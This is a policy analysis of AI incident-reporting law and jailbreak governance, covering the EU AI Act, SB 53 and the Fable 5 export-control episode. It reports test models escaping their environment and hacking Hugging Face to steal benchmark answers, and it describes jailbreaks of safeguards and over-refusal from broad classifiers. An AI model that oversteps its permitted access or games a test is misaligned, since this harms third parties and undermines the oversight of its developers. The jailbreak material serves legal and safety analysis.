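Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has when its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must attack its own model to find weaknesses, reduce the serious risks, protect the model and the machines that hold it, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties also apply to open-weight models above the threshold. They took effect on 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and the maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of turnover.

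The Act's preamble says that protecting these models should take account of "circumvention of safety measures" as well as model theft, though Article 55 itself does not mention jailbreaks. European legislators thus treated a bypassed safeguard as a security problem for the developer, without deciding whether the user who bypasses it is a hacker.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out these duties in more detail. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the AI Office that it complies in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

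Under that chapter, signatories promise safeguards robust enough, given how they release the model, to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and hostile fine-tuning. They must also specify which attackers, including outside criminals and their own staff, their security is meant to keep away from the weights. The security commitment ends once a developer publishes the weights. It also exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download, so it will cover fewer closed models as open-weight ones improve.

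The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A theft of weights that has harmed nobody does not clearly meet this definition. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, and requires a first report within five days. A provider that has not signed the Code could argue that the Act alone does not require such a report.

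The provider must test for jailbreaks and make them harder. Under either text, a successful jailbreak is a serious incident, and has to be reported, only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

### One definition in three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

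The three states also use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian text, which has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage, where the model has given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control;
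- loss of control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to escape its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

No category covers using a prompt to bypass a safeguard. The last one applies when a model deceives its developer, so it doesn't cover a user who deceives the model. A jailbreak is therefore reportable only if a catastrophe follows, for instance if somebody uses a jailbroken model to make a chemical weapon that injures more than 50 people.

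Legislators chose these limits deliberately. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. New York first passed a broader definition that, according to the law firm Willkie (2025), also covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Its list of possible incidents included stolen weights and unauthorised use of a model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that definition with California's and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

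SB 53's whistleblower section uses a wider definition, under which a theft of weights counts if it causes loss of property. An employee whose job is to manage the risk of such thefts can therefore qualify for protection from retaliation, even though the company would not have to report the theft.

None of the three laws sets a standard for resisting attacks. A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it reduces catastrophic risks and protects "unreleased model weights". The developer decides how strong the protection should be. A state can fine a developer for breaking a precise promise, but vague promises are much harder to enforce, so company lawyers have a reason to prefer them.

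The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an annual audit, starting in 2028, by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor must describe any material departure from the rules on frameworks and assess the developer's internal controls. The audit should expose promises the developer is not keeping, but it will not necessarily make those promises stronger.

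In California, Illinois and New York, only the state attorney general can sue a developer for failing to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In Illinois and New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the three states' penalties apply only to large ones. The EU's maximum for a company with revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million.

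### The hack that California did not have to hear about

An incident tested California's definition within eight months. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own test.

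Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the hack. It also reports that Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

LawAI, a legal research institute, rules out three of the four categories because the hack caused no injury and no catastrophic loss. It says the fourth might apply, though this is far from clear. The models got round OpenAI's controls, but a regulator would also have to show that they had deceived OpenAI and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests might not have helped OpenAI, since it had designed the test to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive their developer.

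No outsider manipulated these models, but the case shows how serious an intrusion can be without reaching the threshold. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill.

### Four events under five sets of rules

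The table shows how the reporting rules apply to four events. It assumes that all the rules are in force, the model is large enough to fall under each of them, its provider has signed the EU Code, nobody was injured, and no loss came near $1 billion.

| Rules | Stolen access resold | Jailbreak used for espionage | Leak through planted instructions | Weights stolen, nobody hurt | Recipient and deadline |
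|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No | No, a coding agent is not normally high-risk | Possibly, if a high-risk system leaks personal data | No | National market surveillance authority, normally 15 days |
| EU, largest models, with the Code | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if the breach is serious | Yes | AI Office, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |
| California | No | No | No | No | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days |
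| New York | No | No | No | No | An office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours |
| Illinois | No | No | No | No | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, 72 hours |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, contrasts New York's usual deadline of 72 hours with California's 15 days. The difference doesn't matter for these four events because neither period would start.

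Storm-2139's customers used the model without accessing its weights, so the state laws would not apply. The EU Code might apply if the pictures they generated caused serious harm to the people in them, but a stolen customer key is not in itself a serious breach of the model's security.

The espionage campaign would count in Europe because Claude's involvement led to cyberattacks on other organisations. In the United States, a prosecutor would struggle to show that it counted, even if the losses had passed $1 billion, because the spies approved the main steps. Anthropic could therefore argue that Claude had acted with "meaningful human oversight".

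The duty under Article 55 falls on the model's provider, but the operator is more likely to notice a leak like EchoLeak. If Microsoft finds that its assistant has sent out a customer's files, the company that supplied the underlying model may not know. Separate duties under data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act may still require someone to tell a regulator.

The clearest gap in the state laws is in the reporting of stolen weights. Suppose thieves copy a model in March, and in October somebody uses the copy to make a poison that injures one person. The developer must report the theft only once it discovers that the theft resulted in bodily injury. By then the state has lost seven months in which it could have warned other developers about the thieves.

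New York could close this gap without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements if they would make models safer or developers more transparent. A developer might argue that the office cannot use that power to widen a definition the legislature had just narrowed.

### What "appropriate" robustness can mean

The Act's wording suggests that Article 15 does not require a system to resist every attack. It requires measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, and measures to respond would be unnecessary if providers had to prevent them all. A requirement to resist every attack would also make it unlawful to sell any high-risk system built on a language model.

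A numerical standard, such as a requirement that 99% of attacks fail, might appeal to a regulator but would offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that only just meets the requirement, *p* is 1%, and the chance is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

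A useful standard would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, the attackers' skill and what counts as success. Its results would go out of date when somebody found a new attack technique.

It makes more sense to judge the whole system, including what an attacker would gain from a successful attack. Suppose a hiring tool only ranks applicants, a person reads the CVs before rejecting anyone, and the software flags sudden changes in a ranking. The tool's robustness could be appropriate even if hidden text in a CV sometimes fooled the model. The same model would need much stronger protection if it could also change salaries.

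The technical standards for high-risk systems will come from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose joint AI committee includes many company experts. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The committee missed its original deadline in 2025, which was one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. If the committee does not produce suitable standards, the Commission can write its own specifications. Company experts know the attacks best, but their employers would benefit from a lenient standard, so the Commission should examine the standards closely before endorsing them.

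### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which the company had lobbied against. It wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

The change would deal with incidents like the Hugging Face hack, but it would do little about outsiders who manipulate a model after release, because OpenAI aimed its proposal at models still in development. It would also not make theft of weights reportable unless legislators changed the first category too.

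In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the technology executive Darren Kimura suggests that large companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than their competitors. This objection has some force against a rule that covers every frontier developer, but less against one limited to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the threshold SB 53 already uses for its heaviest duties.

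PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal California legislators made in December to station independent auditors within the companies that build the most advanced models. An on-site auditor could notice a theft or a failed safeguard as it happened, whereas an Illinois auditor might learn of it a year later. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that legislators also want to review SB 53 less than a year after it took effect.

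Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced the bill by early December.

### The White House commitments

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

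On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the companies may have to choose auditors before it is settled what the auditors should check.

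These deadlines concern how companies supervise themselves, not which incidents they must report. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline faces no fine under the accord, though it might face a claim for deceiving customers if it kept advertising an audit that never took place. The accord could still matter more than the state laws in the short term, since Illinois will not require audits until 2028.

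### The costs of heavier duties

OpenAI says its new safeguards for testing and training have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Detailed rules can also become obsolete before they take effect. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument against writing a required success rate into a statute, but a poor one against requiring developers to report stolen weights, since what counts as theft does not change with each new model.

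Incident reports could also help attackers, especially if a description of a working jailbreak became public. The three states exempt these reports from public-records requests, and Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides a confidential way to submit them. But a government office that collects reports of unrepaired weaknesses becomes a target itself. Officials could reduce this risk by initially asking only for the date, the type of attack and whether it is continuing.

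LawAI makes the strongest case for a lower threshold, arguing that governments would want this information before mass harm occurs and that reporting takes little effort. A company already has to investigate the theft of its most valuable property, so telling one office about it in confidence adds perhaps a few days of legal work. The office could then warn other developers while they still had time to protect themselves. The same reasoning supports reporting cyberattacks in which a model did much of the work, as the EU Code already requires.

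The case for reporting every jailbreak is much weaker. If officials spent half an hour on each of the 60,000 successful attacks that one crowd-sourced project collected, they would need about 17 full-time staff for a year, and most of the reports would describe minor or already known weaknesses. Legislators would first need a severity scale that distinguished, for example, an offensive poem from working instructions for a weapon.

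## A jailbreak answered with export controls: the Fable 5 order of June 2026

American states do not require developers to report an ordinary jailbreak, but in June 2026 the federal government responded to one by using export-control law to bar foreigners worldwide from two new Anthropic models. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everybody. The order restricted who could use the models, the only kind of restriction export-control law offers, and did not prohibit anyone from bypassing a safeguard.

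### Three days on sale, almost three weeks off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers meant to block hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability.

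On Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models that evening.

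Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Fable stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

### Two accounts of one flaw

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how the company reacted. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote on X on 13 June that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). An unnamed senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source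 close to Anthropic told the same outlet that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source said Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials might have taken it as a refusal if Anthropic asked for evidence before switching off its main product.

Officials and Anthropic also disagree about what the bypass did. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the unrestricted model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. The company gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write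 the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it, because customers can use those other models too. The more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, not what they could have obtained by using the same technique on a harder target.

A third disagreement concerns China. Tom's Hardware cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak. The letter gives the suspicion some support. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick wrote in it of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere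 could deploy the models. An order restricting who may use a model is a more natural response to access by foreign spies than to a flaw in a classifier.

### What outsiders found, and what nobody has published

The Commerce Department has its own AI testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the finding would be awkward for the department, which had just restricted the model.

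Britain's AI Security Institute had less trouble jailbreaking Fable. It developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the think tank CNAS, reports this, citing Anthropic's own documentation for the model.

In July the non-profit FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while less than $300 was enough to defeat those of each of the other two, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI tested Fable after Anthropic had strengthened it, so the result is weak evidence about the version whose safeguards Amazon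 got past. It does suggest that by July the model the government had singled out was one of the better-defended on the market.

The strongest evidence on either side remains private. Neither Amazon's report nor any government evaluation of it appears to be public, and Lutnick's letters are known mostly from copies that journalists have seen. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked the Commerce Department for its technical evaluations (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to repair the flaw before issuing the order. They wanted answers by 26 June, but no reply appears to be public.

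### A private letter built for shipments

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department usually publishes a list of items that need a licence. It can also tell a single company, by private letter, that a particular transaction needs one. Trade lawyers call this an "is informed" letter.

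According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China that may be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. A private letter suits that purpose because it works quickly and doesn't warn the buyer. It is much less suitable for a consumer product, because the public notices when the product disappears but can't read the reason.

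Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern.

Neither power concerns safeguards. A jailbreak was relevant only as evidence of what a foreign intelligence service might get out of Fable, and the order restricted access by nationality and immigration status, regardless of what people did with the model. It denied Fable to a Canadian nurse who wanted a leaflet translated, but would have let an American criminal who knew Amazon's technique keep using it if Anthropic had been able to tell the two apart.

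The order also relied on novel readings of the law. Export rules control "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify the other item. The Biden administration's 2025 rule on AI exports, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered model weights. Anthropic let customers type questions to its model without sending them the weights.

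A second difficulty is that the department said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they never receive the software or its source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since. When Lutnick wrote the letter, Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. The department could answer that Congress sometimes confirms a power an agency already has, but that would not account for its own three opinions.

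Lutnick's military-intelligence ground has some basis in fact, since a model that finds unknown software flaws would interest foreign spies. But the regulation ties that ground to particular countries, and Lutnick used it to require a licence for Britons and Japanese as well. The House members also noted that the Act requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether the department had skipped both.

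The government's best legal argument would be that Fable exports useful technical information when it gives a user in another country detailed instructions for breaking into a computer. Export rules already cover certain hacking tools, but only software specially designed to generate, control or deliver programs for breaking in. That description hardly fits a general-purpose model whose developer was trying to prevent such use. Even if the argument succeeded, it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, not harmless uses such as translating leaflets.

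### What a provider can do about such a letter

Lutnick's letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence. The regulations allow up to 90 days for a decision, and an individual licence normally specifies who will receive the item. That procedure, which suits a machine going to one factory, does not work for a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

A company can also appeal within 45 days to the Under Secretary who runs the department's export bureau, but the restriction normally stays in force during the appeal. An appeal by Anthropic would have asked the Under Secretary to overrule the Secretary.

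The department's decisions are hard to challenge in court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use against arbitrary government action. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A court might extend some protection to a model's answers, but *Junger* concerned code that a professor wanted to publish, not a commercial service.

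Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and brought the first known lawsuit over the order. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that Lutnick had gone beyond what the export statute allows, and MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes its claim to a "contractual right" to use the model. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so there was little left for the court to cancel.

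Anthropic negotiated. A provider loses money and customers every day its newest product is offline, so a quick concession can cost it less than a lawsuit it would probably win. Other providers would face the same choice, so the department's reading of the law will probably go untested for some time.

### The repair and its price

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the user is notified and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead. Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

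Anthropic's original classifiers sort cybersecurity requests by risk. At one end are requests that Anthropic wants to block every time, such as writing ransomware, and at the other are ordinary tasks, such as fixing a known bug. In between are requests that both attackers and defenders make, such as finding vulnerabilities, which Anthropic aims to block only when other widely available models could not find the same flaw. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless as well. It calls this a "safety margin" and says that Amazon's technique got past the classifiers only for requests within that margin.

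If Anthropic is right, the repair added almost no security and made Fable refuse more defensive work that weaker models would do anyway. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, not future ones, so it is less reassuring than it sounds if the officials are right.

Much of the harm from a wide margin falls on defenders. Bianco (2026) warns in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams during a live attack, while their adversaries work without such limits. A team analysing malicious code asks questions that look much like an attacker's. Until recently, safety tests often rewarded a model simply for refusing. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, launched on 1 December, that also measures whether a model answers harmless requests. A regulator who looked only at successful jailbreaks would push providers towards refusing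 too much.

### A standard that no model can meet

Sacks said publicly that the government wanted this particular jailbreak fixed. On 18 June, *Белый дом требует чуда* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the White House now wanted Fable to be completely invulnerable, which technical specialists dismissed as a fantasy.

Hayum explains why they did. A model learns the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests from examples, and can only approximate it. Better examples improve the approximation, but the model will always accept some harmful requests. Developers can still make these very hard to find. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a defence against which no one had found a universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests) in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. In February Britain's AI Security Institute published a stronger automated method of attack,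 and in April it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

Newer models have the same problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. At those rates, about 50 independent attempts on Astra, or 12 on Neon, would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success. That difference matters, particularly if the provider notices repeated attempts and suspends the account, but a rule that forbade any success would ban both models.

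Such a rule would also be dangerous because, if every provider breaks it, officials can choose whom to punish. Anthropic said that applying the government's standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government applied it to one company, Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon after refusing some military uses of its models. Just Security notes that people were speculating about a connection, but Sacks denied that there was one. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the government would have treated another provider the same way.

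### Two ways to grade a jailbreak

Anthropic and Hayum both concluded that the government and the company had lacked a common way to judge how severe a jailbreak was. Hayum proposed a set of criteria on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. After the models returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a different set, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with partners including Amazon.

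| Question | Draft CJS scale | Hayum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain beyond existing tools? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| On how many kinds of request does it work? | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| How easily can other people get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate criterion |
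| Does it still work in long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate criterion | Depth |
| What is the result? | A level from 0 to 4 | An assessment to which the government matches its response |
| Who would use it? | Developers, in deciding how fast to respond | CAISI and the National Security Agency |

Hayum's depth criterion covers whether a jailbreak keeps working, which the draft scale handles only indirectly. The spies who used Claude Code needed it to keep working for hours, so a jailbreak that produced one forbidden answer and then stopped would have been of little use to them.

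The CJS scale gives a more definite result. An assessor scores the jailbreak on each of the four axes, and the total determines its level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may then raise the level, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in very widely used software, but may not lower it.

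Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at level 0, however easy or well known the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have received a serious rating, because it would have given the attacker a way into a vast number of computers. A jailbreak that produces the same answer today is rated level 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

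This is a sensible way to measure harm, but the two sides disagreed about the facts needed to apply the scale, so both could have applied it honestly and reached opposite conclusions. On Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, weaker models could do everything that Fable did, so the capability gain was zero and the government had shut down a model over a level 0 jailbreak. On the officials' account, the technique opened the full abilities of Mythos, which would put it at or near the top of the scale.

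### Who sets the baseline?

The result depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic's draft includes other publicly available AI models but is less clear about jailbroken ones. FAR.AI jailbroke two of Fable's rivals for under $300 each. If an assessor counts a jailbroken rival as an existing tool, a jailbreak of Fable adds little to what an attacker with $300 could already do, and its severity level falls. One provider's weak safeguards would then lower the official severity of every other provider's failures. If the assessor ignores jailbroken rivals, the scale exaggerates what the attacker has gained.

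The baseline also rises whenever a developer releases a more capable model. A jailbreak rated level 3 in June could drop to level 1 by December even if nobody has fixed anything. The lower rating would be accurate as a comparison with the alternatives, but the total danger to the public would have risen. A regulator who relied on the scale alone might conclude that things were improving, so somebody also needs to track what attackers can do with all the available models together.

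Another problem with adding up the four scores is that a very dangerous technique known only to one trustworthy researcher can get the same total as a mildly useful one that is widely available online, even though the first needs a quiet, thorough repair and the second a fast one.

Software security has had similar problems for two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws on a ten-point scale. Even on this mature scale, assessors can disagree widely about a single flaw, as they did when EchoLeak received both a 9.3 and a 7.5. Security teams now often combine a severity score with a separate estimate of how likely attackers are to use the flaw, and jailbreak assessors would probably have to do the same.

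A provider that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a commercial interest in the grade. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level guards against one kind of leniency, but the provider could be just as lenient earlier, when it decides how much the attacker gained. The provider usually has the best information, since it can run the technique against its own model, but it also has to pay for the repair and explain the result to investors and officials. FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, tests models for many of the leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that these developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

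A government assessor would have a different bias, towards overrating jailbreaks, because an official who underrates one may have to answer for an attack, while overrating one mostly inconveniences other people. Amazon also had mixed interests, since it invests in Anthropic and sells its own models. The person who finds a jailbreak, the provider and a public body should score it separately and publish their scores once it is safe to do so. Everyone could then see which axis any disagreement was about.

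### The process by December 2026

Hayum wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for taking in reports of jailbreaks, reproducing each one, trying it on other developers' models and assessing its severity. The government would then choose a proportionate response, from asking for a fix to checking users' identities or, at the extreme, cutting off public access. In June it went almost straight to cutting off access. Testing the technique on other models would have addressed the main factual dispute within days.

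There was no public sign of such a process by early December. The government has mostly relied on cooperation before release. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for early access (Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). Developers could give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. According to Fox Business, officials had told Anthropic that Fable would be the framework's first test case. Early testing can catch some jailbreaks, but the framework did not settle what should happen when someone finds one after release.

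To get its models back, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks. The duty to notify therefore comes from one company's promise, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant.

On 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it with CVSS and reports that it considers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A common scale should help companies and officials understand each other. But the Forum's members are the companies whose failures would be graded, and no law attaches a consequence to any grade.

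The export power remains available. When Lutnick ended the June controls, he said the bureau had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not concede that the department had lacked authority to impose the controls. In the letter of 26 June, he had reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Another provider could therefore receive a similar letter without knowing what level of risk would trigger it or what repair would end the controls.

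Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish technical criteria for the models that concern it. That would give providers some warning, but it would still regulate jailbreaks through users' nationality. A better power would let the government suspend a particular dangerous ability for a few days, but require it to show the provider the evidence and get a judge's approval for any longer suspension. Congress would have to create this power, because the export statute does not provide it.

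## Researchers who test safeguards: the refused copyright exemption and the call for a safe harbour

The Fable 5 order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model, as an attacker would, into doing work that its classifiers should have blocked. Nobody can show that a safeguard fails without making it fail, so rules against manipulating models also apply to people who find flaws and report them. A doctoral student with a monthly subscription, who lacks Amazon's lawyers and its stake in Anthropic, may reasonably decide to avoid this research.

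### From a closed account to a criminal charge

The most likely penalty for researchers is a closed account. A provider can close one without going to court, and its automated checks may not distinguish a researcher from a criminal, because their prompts look alike. In January 2024 Gary Marcus and Reid Southen published evidence that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen, then did so again when Southen opened a new account. Academics often need the same accounts for their other research, so they can lose several projects over one risky test.

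A claim for breach of contract is less likely, even though providers' terms commonly forbid bypassing safeguards and a researcher who does so has probably broken them. Lawsuits are expensive and make a company look bad. Park and Albert add that companies with experienced security teams seldom threaten researchers, because they know threats lead to fewer reports. Occasionally a company sues to frighten others, even though it expects to lose money.

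Section 1201 is a more remote risk, because it applies only if a safeguard counts as a lock on a copyrighted work. But even at the statutory minimum of $200 per act, a researcher whose automated test got past a filter 1,000 times would face a claim for $200,000.

A CFAA prosecution is the least likely of these risks. No court has held that jailbreaking a model from one's own account is hacking, and the Justice Department has promised not to charge good-faith security researchers. But a conviction can mean prison, and university lawyers often prefer to avoid even a small risk, including for research that is common and probably lawful. A university may therefore stop a study that no provider has objected to.

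### The request for an exemption

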